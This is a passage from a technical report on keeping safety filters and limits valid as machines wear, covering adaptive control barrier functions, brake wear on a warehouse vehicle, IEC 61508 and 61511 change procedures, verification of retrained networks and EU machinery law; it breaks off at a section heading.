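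In an invented example, B is 1 metre per second squared, and engineers initially know only that θ lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and that φ is at most 0.1. The true values are 0.9 and 0.02. In some control cycles, the filter receives a measurement of the train's acceleration, with random noise. If the train accelerates at 0.47 under a command of 0.5 and at −0.43 under a command of −0.5, changing the command by 1 has changed the acceleration by 0.90, which is an estimate of θ.

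One such pair is not enough. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of 0.07. To keep the chance of a wrong bound to one in a million, the filter must allow 4.75 standard errors, or 0.34. The lower bound is then 0.56, which is worse than the engineers' original 0.7. But if 50 pairs average 0.90, θ must lie between about 0.85 and 0.95. When the train coasts, u is zero, so the measured acceleration is φ. If 64 such measurements average 0.02, φ is at most 0.05.

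| | Initial bounds | After the measurements | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.9 |
| φ | At most 0.1 | At most 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Guaranteed braking | 0.60 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Braking distance from 20 m/s | 333 m | 250 m | 227 m |

With a control cycle of one second and the train moving at 20 metres per second, the filter would at first forbid a command of 0.5 within 376 metres of the stopping point. After the measurements, it would forbid that command only within 284 metres.

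Feng and colleagues add two statistical precautions. First, each update uses up part of a total failure probability that engineers set in advance, and once that is gone, the program can no longer tighten the bounds from new measurements. Second, the part of the program that chooses which measurements to combine must do so before seeing their values, so that it can't pick the most favourable ones.

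An ageing machine needs updates throughout its life, and they must all share such a budget. Weekly updates for 20 years make about 1,000, so a total risk of one in a million leaves one in a billion for each. The allowance rises from 4.75 to 6.0 standard errors, and the filter needs about 60 percent more measurements for the same precision. Collecting them is feasible, but the calculation now relies on the noise following a normal distribution even at one-in-a-billion extremes, and a few thousand measurements are too few to check that.

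### What estimation gains

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive filters in simulation on trains, an aircraft and a robot. They compared them with controllers that had no filter and with filters that kept their initial cautious bounds. The scores are average returns, so higher is better:

| Task | No filter | Fixed cautious filter | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttling over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
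| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |

With either filter, the controllers did not crash in any task. Without one, they crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, and in four of the five settings they still crashed occasionally afterwards.

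In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive filter recovered between about half and nearly all of the score lost with the fixed filter. The robot depended entirely on adaptation, because the filter could not let it cross the river until the bridge was located. The controller learned that it had to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank. An adaptive filter can therefore reward a controller for gathering information. A vehicle might similarly make a short brake test before entering a busy aisle.

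The scores don't directly measure minutes saved. A train's score, for example, combines travel time with penalties for overshooting. As in the earlier vehicle simulation, the absence of crashes can't show whether a real machine meets the proofs' assumptions.

### Adaptive control barrier functions

The train's filter first estimates the bounds and then checks the action. Kamaldar's method links the two steps, so the estimate changes faster when the machine comes close to danger.

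How fast a control barrier function h falls towards zero, the edge of the safe region, can depend on something unknown, such as air drag. Kamaldar therefore defines an energy with three parts:

energy = −ln(h / (1 + h)) + κV + ½ × weighted square of the estimation error

The first part of the energy grows without limit as the machine approaches the edge of the safe region, where h is zero. It is 0.7 when h is 1, 2.4 when h is 0.1 and 4.6 when h is 0.01. V measures how far the machine is from its target, and κ sets how much that distance counts. The rule for updating the estimate cancels the terms through which the estimation error could raise the energy. If the energy stays finite, h never reaches zero, so the machine stays in the safe region.

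Kamaldar proves that this works for any constant parameter within a known range, even if the estimate never reaches the true value. That matters because a vehicle that drives steadily all day provides little information about its drag. The filter also permits every action that a comparable robust filter would. In simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone, it regained performance that robust filters lost.

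The proof depends on the assumption that the true parameter is constant, so the estimation error (the estimate minus the true value) changes only when the estimate does. If the true value also drifts, the energy contains an extra term that the update rule doesn't cancel. Kamaldar considers this assumption a reasonable approximation for slow changes, whose effect engineers could treat as a disturbance, and leaves a version for slowly changing parameters to future work.

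Brake wear is a further problem because it changes the effect of a command, which Kamaldar's equations treat as known exactly. The unknown parameter in those equations describes an added effect, such as drag or wind. Unlike a drag coefficient, the θ in the train example can represent weakened brakes.

Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, do allow the unknown parameter to affect how a machine responds to commands. Their method is for machines with a fast and a slow part, such as a motor whose electrical current changes much faster than the speed of the vehicle it drives. The filter demands an extra reserve:

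extra reserve = sensitivity of the rule × β(t)

Here β(t) is a known bound on how wrong the estimate can be at time t. As the estimate improves, β can shrink and the filter permits more. The true parameter is again constant. However, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami mention earlier adaptive methods for control inputs whose limits vary over time, which is closer to the case of a worn brake.

### When an old bound becomes false

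A correct bound on a constant stays correct. The train's filter therefore replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one, and Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never change a state's classification from safe to unsafe.

Suppose the train's equipment then wears and θ falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The train can now brake at 0.73 metres per second squared, but the filter still uses 0.80. From 20 metres per second, the train needs 274 metres to stop instead of 250. If it starts braking at the last moment the filter allows, it passes the stopping point at almost 6 metres per second. New measurements would show the weaker response, but the program would reject the resulting lower bound because it is looser than the old one.

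*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator for safety filters that act in separate time steps. The estimator keeps a set of all the parameter values that fit the data. Each measurement rules out some values, so the set can only shrink.

To see the effect of wear, suppose the warehouse vehicle's deceleration starts at 4.85 metres per second squared and falls by 0.005 a day, and that each measurement is accurate to within 0.15. One program keeps only the values that fit every measurement so far. Another first lowers the bottom of its old range by 0.01 for every day that has passed, which is twice the actual wear:

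| Day | True value | Range from the new measurement | Set that only shrinks | Set that loosens with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.85 | 4.70–5.00 | 4.70–5.00 | 4.70–5.00 |
| 30 | 4.70 | 4.60–4.90 | 4.70–4.90 | 4.60–4.90 |
| 60 | 4.55 | 4.45–4.75 | 4.70–4.75 | 4.45–4.75 |
| 90 | 4.40 | 4.25–4.55 | Empty | 4.25–4.55 |

On day 60, the shrinking set is narrower than ever, but it no longer contains the true value. A switching filter that relied on 4.70 would let the vehicle hit an obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second. The set becomes empty only on day 90, when no value fits all the measurements, so an empty set is a useful but late warning.

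The set that widens with time always contains the true value. In this example, the old measurements don't narrow the range any further than the new ones do, because 30 days of wear could change the brakes by more than the error in a single measurement. If the vehicle measured its brakes every day, the older data would still help narrow the range.

### How fast must a bound loosen?

A filter can repeat the validity-period calculation every day, starting from the lower bound at the last measurement and subtracting the fastest plausible wear since then. The earlier brake test with 16 stops gave a lower bound of 4.68 metres per second squared. With a fastest plausible loss of 0.01 a day, the filter's braking distance from 6 metres per second should grow like this:

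| Days since the test | Guaranteed deceleration | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 m/s² | 3.85 m |
| 18 | 4.50 m/s² | 4.00 m |
| 36 | 4.32 m/s² | 4.17 m |
| 68 | 4.00 m/s² | 4.50 m |

This rule becomes slightly stricter every day, whereas a fixed rule keeps the same distance until its validity period ends. The program can apply each reduction while the vehicle is parked, so that no update takes effect at full speed.

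After 68 days without a new measurement, the filter is as cautious as a robust filter that uses 4.0 from the start. If the brakes might lose 0.05 a day, it loses its advantage over the robust filter within two weeks. Adaptation therefore helps only if the owner can measure the machine often enough for how fast it might wear.

Feng and colleagues use a similar device for a train on a track of unknown slope. The slope adds an acceleration that depends on the train's position, and they assume that it changes by at most k per metre of track. After each measurement, the filter's upper bound y on this acceleration rises according to

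y′ = kv

where v is the train's speed, so y rises by k for every metre travelled. If k is 0.002 and a measurement shows that the slope adds at most 0.1 metres per second squared, the bound is 0.3 after 100 metres. The filter also allows for the slope getting steeper while the train is braking. It never assumes more than a known maximum for the whole track.

To use this for wear, an engineer would replace distance with time or the number of hard stops, and prove the rule again for the new formula. Finding a trustworthy k would be harder. Railway engineers can limit how abruptly a slope changes when they build a track, but nobody designs a wear rate. At Richmond, corrosion rates in neighbouring pieces of pipe could differ by a factor of up to 16. A count of hard stops also misses damage while the vehicle stands still, such as rust on a brake disc.

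For slow wear, the loosening between journeys matters far more than the loosening during one. If a vehicle's deceleration D falls at a rate r, its reserve, the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2D), shrinks by an extra

v²r / (2D²)

every second. At 6 metres per second, with D at 4.5 and a loss of 0.01 a day, this is about a ten-millionth of a metre per second. For brakes that overheat and lose 0.05 metres per second squared every second, it is 4 centimetres per second. A filter for overheating brakes should include this term, while one for slow wear can keep D constant during each journey.

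Engineers can also treat drift as a disturbance, as Kamaldar suggests. Liu and colleagues already allow for a bounded disturbance at every time step, but the total drift must stay within that bound, however slowly it builds up. If the bound leaves a margin of 0.1 metres per second squared, wear that adds 0.005 a day uses it up in 20 days. Somebody must then measure the machine and restart the estimate.

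### Returning to a backup controller

A program can also discard what it has learned whenever new data contradict it. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) describes such a method, ETSO, for small four-rotor drones. ETSO tunes a controller's settings instead of checking its individual actions, but the problem is similar because safe settings can become unsafe.

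The drone flies one round with a given setting and receives a score for how closely it passed a series of points. A statistical model uses these scores to predict how other settings would perform and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. ETSO tries only settings whose pessimistic prediction is above a safety threshold. If any round's score differs too much from its prediction, ETSO deletes nearly all its data, returns to a cautious backup controller and explores again from there.

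The safety argument assumes that the backup controller is safe in every condition the drone may encounter and that a minimum time passes between changes. It also assumes that ETSO detects every change that matters, and that the settings in use when the change occurs don't make the drone crash before ETSO reacts.

In one simulated test, Holzapfel and colleagues reduced the strength of a lower-level controller to 65 percent. A comparison method that kept exploring with its old data crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO and a method that had stopped exploring before the change did not crash. On a real drone with the strength reduced to 40 percent, the two comparison methods each crashed in 2 of 10 runs, and ETSO crashed in none. Ten runs are too few to establish that ETSO is safer, because a method that crashes a quarter of the time would still complete ten runs without a crash about one time in 18.

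These changes were sudden, as ETSO requires. ETSO also requires the machine to stay unchanged for a minimum time, which never happens with slow wear. Because ETSO keeps adding new scores to its model, its prediction can follow a slow decline, just as the monitor that updates its own baseline can. Holzapfel and colleagues tightened the alarm threshold because the theoretical one rises over time and could miss later changes.

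Choosing a backup is also harder for some machines. The drone's firmware includes cautious settings that the researchers could use, but the obvious backup for the warehouse vehicle is full braking, which relies on the brakes that wear. A better backup would limit the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second as soon as the data look wrong. At that speed, even brakes at half their original strength stop it in 0.45 metres.

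### How much change each method allows

The methods differ in what may change while the machine runs:

| Method | What may change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter | Any parameter in the assumed range | It must never leave the range |
| Filters combined at run time | Which obstacles are known | The obstacles stand still and the robot responds as before |
| Train with unknown θ and φ | Only the bounds | θ and φ are constant |
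| Train on an unknown slope | The slope | At most k per metre of track |
| Barrier function linked to the estimate | Only the estimate | The parameter is constant |
| Barrier function with a reserve of β(t) | The estimate and its error bound | The parameter is constant and the bound is known |
| Shrinking parameter set | The disturbance at each step | The parameter is constant and the disturbance is bounded |
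| ETSO | The machine or its task, suddenly | Changes are far enough apart and the backup is always safe |

Of these, only the slope method limits the rate of a gradual change, and that limit is per metre of track, not per day. An allowance that grows between measurements would fit naturally in the reserve of β(t), but Krishnamurthy and Khorrami prove their results only for a constant parameter. An owner who wants to use an adaptive filter on ageing equipment should therefore ask its supplier for the assumed wear rate and a proof that includes it.

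### When no safe action remains

Even a well-designed bound can become false when it is too late to stop safely. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 6 metres per second, 4.1 metres from an obstacle. The filter assumes a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, so the vehicle needs 4.0 metres to stop and has 0.1 metres to spare. A brake leak then reduces the deceleration to 4.0 metres per second squared. The vehicle now needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle unless it can steer away.

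If the filter learns of the loss at once, its optimisation problem has no solution, and the vehicle's behaviour depends on how the programmers handled that case:

| Response | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | 1.8 m/s |
| Continue with the old filter, which brakes 0.1 metres later | 2.0 m/s |
| Pass on the learned controller's command to keep driving | 6.0 m/s |

Programmers therefore need to define an action for states where the filter finds no safe one. Feng and colleagues require a proof that the filter always has at least one permitted action, but the proof covers only states where the bounds are true. Full braking is an obvious last resort for a train or a warehouse vehicle. A drone with a failing motor can't simply stop, so its engineers have to work out the least harmful response in advance.

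The filter often can't distinguish between having no safe action available and having bounds that are too wide. It should brake in both cases, because early braking reduces the impact if there is no safe action and only causes a needless stop if the bounds are too wide.

In Corsi and colleagues' method, if the new filter doesn't cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a new filter does. This is safe for their robot because the old filter keeps it inside an area it has already seen, and the obstacles don't move. With worn brakes, the old filter's assumption has failed, so keeping that filter can make the collision worse.

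A machine can sometimes recover after it has broken its safety limit. Suppose a pressure vessel is running at 4.0 megapascals when a new wall measurement lowers its limit to 3.9. The operator can still bring the pressure down, because a margin separates this limit from the true one. Liu and colleagues analyse this kind of recovery, in which a filter steers a machine back towards its safe set after it has left. The vehicle can recover this way only if its filter's margin is larger than the distance that the failure adds.

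For a sudden loss, that margin can be large. If one of two brake circuits might fail and leave half the braking, the vehicle needs 7.2 metres to stop from full speed, even with new brakes and a perfect estimate. An adaptive filter can reduce only the distance reserved for slow wear, and only if somebody measures the wear in time. To reduce the rest, the owner has to change the machine, for example by adding a second, independent brake. If that brake delivers at least 4 metres per second squared on its own, 4.5 metres would be enough.

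## What must be shown before a changed limit takes effect?

A correct new limit can still leave a machine unsafe, for instance if a technician enters it in the safety filter but not in the laser scanner. Two international standards set out the established procedure for preventing this. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) explains what operators must do under both when they change a safety system. The guideline has since reached its sixth revision, and *Recommended guidelines for the application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, from the same association (now called Offshore Norge), describes the latest adjustments as minor.

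The same steps apply to the warehouse vehicle. Suppose its brake monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle's rules are based on a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but it averages only 4.3 in 16 fully loaded test stops.

### Restricting operation and finding the cause

With the old number, a switching filter starts braking 3.6 metres from an obstacle, but the vehicle now needs about 4.2 metres to stop. Until the number changes, the owner needs a compensating measure, a temporary replacement for the missing protection. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association tells operators to identify such measures in advance, set a maximum repair time and decide what to do if the repair takes longer. According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the standard now calls for compensating measures whenever a safety function is out of service while the hazard is present.

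Lowering the vehicle's speed doesn't correct the filter, because the filter calculates the braking distance from the speed. At 3 metres per second, it starts braking 0.9 metres from the obstacle, but the vehicle needs 1.05 metres to stop. At any speed, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 37 percent of the speed at which it began braking. A lower speed does help the scanner, because its protective field stays 5.73 metres long. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle needs only about 4.5 metres of field, including the delays and fixed supplements, so the scanner stops it in time even though the filter is wrong.

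The owner must also find out why the brakes are weak. In *So What's an Impact Analysis?*, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, advises engineers to keep asking why a problem happened until they find the root cause. If oil has leaked onto the linings, the remedy is to stop the leak and fit new linings. The Norwegian guideline treats replacing a part with an identical one as maintenance, not modification, so the old limit can stay if a brake test confirms it. The rest of the procedure applies to owners who keep the worn brakes in service and change the limit.

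### Tracing the old number

Before setting the new limit, the technician subtracts the earlier allowances for measurement uncertainty and wear during the tests from the test average, which leaves a reliable deceleration of 4.18 metres per second squared. If this falls by 0.005 a day, an assumed deceleration of 4.0 remains valid for 36 days.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association requires a written procedure for modifications such as changing a trip point because operating conditions have changed. The procedure must include an impact analysis, which IEC 61508 defines as working out how a change to one function or component will affect others. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that the standards require this analysis but do not explain how to do it. Their procedure begins with traceability information, the records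 that link a requirement to the code, documents and tests that depend on it. They write that the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without these records.

For the vehicle, the analysis should find at least these four numbers:

| Where the old deceleration was used | Old number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's braking distance from 6 m/s | 3.6 m | 4.5 m |
| Scanner's protective field | 5.73 m | 6.72 m |
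| Trip speed before the blind corner | 5.87 m/s | 5.23 m/s |
| Deceleration that the brake monitor expects | 5.0 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |

The filter should use 4.0, which the brakes will still deliver at the end of the validity period, while the monitor should check the brakes against 4.3, which they deliver now. If both used 4.0, the monitor would not detect wear until braking fell below 4.0.

Linked models like those Stolz and colleagues propose could find some of these entries automatically. Most owners have to search for them by hand, and not all do so thoroughly. ABB, which sells safety systems, reports in *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* that many organisations make only limited use of their change procedures, which increases the risk of overlooking a change's real effect.

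The impact analysis also determines how much work to repeat. In principle, after every change the engineers return to the first affected phase of the safety lifecycle, which runs from hazard analysis through design and testing to decommissioning, and repeat all the later phases. If the hazard analysis assumed that the vehicle could pass the blind corner at 6 metres per second, they have to start with the hazard analysis rather than the software.

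The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association allows less than a full test for limited software changes if the impact analysis shows which reviews and partial tests are enough. For a changed threshold or timer, it recommends a partial test of the equipment that the safety system protects, and a review of related equipment, software connections and the operator's display. For the vehicle, this means making several full stops with the new filter and checking on paper that, for instance, a field one metre longer doesn't touch the shelves when the vehicle turns corners.

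If a safety system predates these standards, the Norwegian guideline requires any change to meet at least the original design basis. The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2023) recommends periodically reviewing whether such a system is still technically suitable and how people manage it.

### Which proofs can the owner keep?

Some safety proofs use letters where others use numbers. Suppose a filter acts every T seconds, and B is the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The filter may let the vehicle continue at its present speed v for one more cycle if

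distance to the obstacle ≥ v·T + v² / (2B)

An engineer can prove once that this rule prevents collisions for any positive T and B, so the proof doesn't need to change when the brakes wear. At 6 metres per second, with T at 0.1 seconds, the wear increases the required distance from 4.2 metres to 5.1. The engineer only has to check the proof's assumptions, which are that the brakes will deliver a deceleration of at least 4.0 metres per second squared for the whole validity period and that the filter still acts at least every 0.1 seconds. Feng and colleagues built their adaptive filters on proofs of this kind.

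The check is short, but it depends entirely on the brake test. The proof also doesn't cover whether the program reads the new value everywhere, so somebody has to test that separately. Engineers can't use this short check for a filter they computed in advance for particular numbers, like those of Corsi and colleagues. They must compute the filter again if the machine's response changes.

Large systems have many proofs that depend on one another. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on designing computer hardware for AI, uses a graph to record which definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs depend on which others. After a change, a program rechecks only the changed items and everything that depends on them. In a five-step design for multiplying matrices, this reduced queries to the proof software from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster.

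The paper proves that such reuse is sound if, among other conditions, the graph has no cycles and its record of dependencies is complete. For ageing machinery, completeness will be harder to achieve than speed. If somebody entered the braking distance into the scanner by hand at installation, the graph will have no link between the two, and after that distance changes the program will keep a proof about the scanner that is no longer valid.

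*Learning to Formulate* also covers changes that only add constraints. Anything true of all permitted actions remains true when fewer actions are permitted. This result would help an owner who adds half a metre of braking distance as a precaution while the brakes are still as good as assumed. It does not by itself cover worn brakes, because wear makes one of the proof's assumptions false. A stricter rule may also leave the filter with no permitted action, so a proof that it always has at least one may no longer hold.

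### What a retrained neural network needs

If the filter is sound, the safety argument need not depend on the learned controller, so tests of the controller with the new filter can focus on whether the vehicle still does its work. In simulations by Stolz and colleagues, the original controller worked tolerably well with a corrected filter. The owner should also count the hard stops in these tests, because a stricter filter may intervene more often and wear the brakes faster than the calculation assumed.

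A neural network needs separate evidence if it acts without a filter or is itself the filter. Verification software can sometimes prove a property of a network, such as "it always brakes when an obstacle is within 3.6 metres". Many networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and the software has to rule out a violation in all of them. It can often do this for large groups of combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

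*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how to reuse part of this work when engineers ask several related questions about the same network. For example, if the software has found that no violation can occur while units 4 and 9 are both active, it can skip that quarter of all combinations in a later question that only adds conditions to the earlier one.

A limit that becomes stricter with wear usually has the opposite effect. If the network must now brake within 4.5 metres of an obstacle, the software has to search for violations between 0 and 4.5 metres instead of 0 and 3.6. The old proof still covers the first 3.6 metres, but the finding about units 4 and 9 may be false in the remaining 0.9 metres. If the limit returns to 3.6 metres once the brakes are replaced, a proof for 4.5 metres covers it completely.

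Retraining the network creates a larger difficulty because it changes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Units 4 and 9 may then respond to different things than before. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites several methods for verifying changed networks, including simplified copies and networks whose weights have shifted. These methods can reuse the most from earlier verification when the old and new networks are similar. A controller retrained from scratch may have almost nothing in common with its predecessor, so it needs new proofs or tests.

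Tests alone support only modest claims. Stolz and colleagues made 500 runs for each combination of vehicle and repair. If 500 independent runs contain no collision, an engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the collision rate is below about 0.6 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent runs without a collision, in a simulator that represents the worn machine accurately.

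### Review, installation and the next test

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's procedure requires people from all the relevant disciplines to take part in reviewing a change. The guideline also suggests that the operator consider third-party assessment or re-certification after a major modification. Myklebust and colleagues mention products that assessors did not approve, or that reached the market months or even years late, because the impact analysis was inadequate.

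A reviewer who sees only the final number can do little to check it. At Richmond, a reviewer would have had to ask which component the engineer had calculated the 0.9-millimetre minimum for. For the vehicle, the reviewer should receive all 16 test results, the load and the floor condition, and recalculate the 4.0.

Software can help review a neural network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that a verifier can produce a proof that a separate, trusted program checks, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the verifier. These proofs tend to be extremely large, and the paper describes how to remove steps that the conclusion doesn't need.

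Before installation, the operator must inform and train the people affected and update the documents. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, tells its inspectors in *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* to expect records of parameter settings, controlled access to software functions and backups, even for safety functions that reduce risk only slightly. A technician should change the vehicle's filter, scanner and trip speed together while the vehicle is parked.

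If the new software fails, restoring the previous version also restores the braking distance of 3.6 metres, which is known to be wrong. The fallback from a tightened limit should therefore be to park the vehicle or restrict its operation, for example to the speed of 5 metres per second at which the scanner can protect. An owner who loosens a limit after fitting new brakes can safely return to the old one.

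The last step is to set the date of the next test. The 36 days count from the brake test, not from the approval. If the review takes 20 days and the vehicle keeps making one hard stop a day, the new limit will be valid for only 16 days once it takes effect. An owner who follows API's precaution and tests after half the period should already have tested again on day 18. Lowering the assumed deceleration from 4.0 to 3.9 would add 20 days. Parking the vehicle during the review would preserve all 36 days, because only hard stops wear the brakes in this example.

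SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has published a procedure for recalculating failure rates from operating data and adjusting test intervals to match. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association also lets a real shutdown replace a planned test if the shutdown yields equivalent information, covers the same equipment and happens in the last half of the interval. This substitution works for a valve that either closes or doesn't, but one emergency stop measures a slowly weakening brake too imprecisely to replace 16 test stops.

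### Safety cases that follow the machine

The evidence for a change often goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) notes growing awareness that these arguments can become outdated as operating conditions change. It proposes a framework that combines design-stage proofs, monitoring during operation and updates to the argument.

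*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) attributes the dynamic safety case to Denney and colleagues. It also describes an approach that updates the probability of each claim using counts from operation. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle brakes too weakly in fewer than 1 percent of hard stops. If an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 300 hard stops with adequate braking raise the probability of the claim to 95 percent. If braking were too weak in one of the 300, the probability would be 80 percent.

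The calculation gives all 300 stops equal weight. At one hard stop a day, the earliest are ten months old, and the brakes have worn since then. An engineer who keeps adding adequate stops to the count may therefore grow more confident while the brakes weaken. To prevent this, the engineer could give old stops less weight or record the measured deceleration instead of a pass or fail.

*CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how confident anyone can be about the probability of failure. *A Subjective Logic-based method* addresses this by giving each claim separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A claim with few observations is therefore scored differently from one with many mixed results.

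*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each learned component's assumptions, such as sensor quality and response time, and keeping them under version control with the operating evidence. A component should report a degraded status when an assumption fails. For the vehicle, one such assumption would be "deceleration at least 4.0 until the next test".

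So far, these publications offer methods more than results from years of use on ageing machines. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life as an open challenge. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles, including too much evidence from operation, the computation needed to revise arguments automatically and a lack of common standards. A single vehicle with four dependent numbers could avoid most of these obstacles, since a spreadsheet with test dates would keep its safety case current.

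### Should software change a limit by itself?

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association takes the conservative position that people must review, approve and plan every modification of a safety system before making it. HSE's requirement for controlled access to software functions has a similar purpose. A program that changed the braking distance every night would bypass both the review and the access control. It might also act on readings from a drifting sensor, and nobody would have checked what else depends on the braking distance.

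The argument against requiring review is that a limit people know to be wrong stays in force until the review ends. If the review takes 20 days, the old filter will handle about 20 hard stops, and in each one the vehicle could hit an obstacle at up to 2.2 metres per second. Myklebust and colleagues do not argue for automatic updates, but they remind engineers that "doing nothing will also carry risks". Adaptive filters like those of Feng and colleagues change their bounds during operation without any review.

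Compensating measures, such as slowing or parking the vehicle, weaken the case for changing a limit before review is finished. An owner can take them within minutes while reviewers decide what the filter's limit should be. But these restrictions mean lost work, which creates pressure to lift them early. They also have to begin promptly, and at night or in a remote plant nobody may be there to impose them.

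One compromise lets software tighten a limit at once but requires a person to approve loosening it, because a mistaken loosening can injure somebody, while a mistaken tightening usually only reduces production. This works well when the vehicle is parked. The software can raise the braking distance from 3.6 to 4.5 metres overnight, and a technician who later fits new linings has to show by test that 3.6 is safe again.

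The rule can make the limit too strict when measurements are noisy. Suppose the software makes one test stop a week and always keeps the lowest result. With a scatter of 0.2 metres per second squared, after a year it would underestimate the braking deceleration by about 0.45 metres per second squared, even if the brakes had not worn at all. If people then routinely approve requests to loosen the limit to keep the vehicles moving, the approval no longer protects anyone. The software should therefore tighten the limit based on an average of the readings, with a proper allowance for uncertainty, rather than on every bad reading.

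### When tightening creates the hazard

Tightening one limit can make another part of the machine less safe. The reactor described earlier is permitted to produce 70 kilowatts of heat, and its cooler can remove 100 when healthy. Suppose a monitor detects a worn bearing in the cooling pump, and software immediately limits the pump to 60 percent of full speed. If cooling falls in proportion, the cooler can remove only 60 kilowatts, so the reactor overheats at its permitted load even though the bearing is safer.

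When BP lowered the pressure limit at Texas City, it also reduced how much vapour the relief valves could carry. A program that assumed the change was harmless because it tightened the limit would have made the same mistake as BP, with no meeting where someone might have objected.

It can be unclear whether raising or lowering a limit is more cautious. In the battery simulations by Yuan and colleagues, the listed voltage limit rose as the cell aged, so a program that only lowered limits would not have applied the listed increases. For a vehicle already moving towards an obstacle, a stricter braking distance may leave the filter with no permitted action.

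The compromise should therefore let software tighten a limit only within a range that people have already reviewed. For the vehicle, reviewers could check once that the filter, scanner field and corner speed work together for every deceleration from 5.0 down to 4.0. The software could then choose any value in that range while the vehicle is parked, and change all the dependent numbers with it. Below 4.0, it would keep the vehicle parked and call a technician. For the reactor, reviewers would set the order of steps. The software would first reduce the permitted heat to less than 60 kilowatts, then wait until the reaction has slowed before slowing the pump.

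## What do regulators require when equipment or its limits change?

Suppose the owner of the warehouse vehicle raises the filter's braking distance from 3.6 to 4.5 metres because the brakes are worn. Whether anyone outside the company must approve the change depends on the industry. European machinery law requires a new assessment only if a change counts as a substantial modification. US medical device law lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance. US nuclear plant licences expire unless the operator shows it can manage ageing for another term.

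### Substantial modifications under EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under the directive, a substantial modification could require a new CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. But as the Law Society of Ireland explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the directive gave little guidance on which changes were substantial, so national bodies, manufacturers and safety consultants had to judge for themselves.

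The Regulation defines the term. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine therefore needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

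Applied to the warehouse vehicle, the definition probably gives these results:

| Event | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes lose a fifth of their force | No | Nobody has modified the vehicle |
| A technician fits identical new linings | No | This is a repair that keeps the vehicle compliant |
| A technician raises the filter's braking distance to 4.5 metres | Probably not | The change reduces a risk and needs no new device |
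| The owner raises the top speed and has to connect a second scanner to the safety controls | Yes, if the manufacturer did not plan it | The risk is greater and the new device changes the safety controls |
| The owner fits stronger brakes that could tip the load, and has to add stabilisers | Yes, if the manufacturer did not plan it | There is a new hazard that requires measures for stability |
| The owner retrains the driving controller | Usually not | The existing filter and scanner may still cover the risk |

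Retraining could count as a substantial modification if the new controller runs the equipment in a way that the existing protection can't handle. It could also increase a risk without counting as one. For example, if the new controller brakes hard more often, the brakes need more frequent tests, but a test is neither a new protective device nor a measure for stability or strength.

The definition also seems to miss a more obvious danger, which is a technician changing the braking distance back to 3.6 metres while the brakes are still worn. This increases the risk of a collision, but the fix is to restore the right number rather than add a device. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't cover the change, so other law has to prevent it. A distributor who made the same change before delivering a new vehicle would face a stricter test, because distributors take on the manufacturer's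 duties whenever a modification might affect compliance.

### What a new assessment involves

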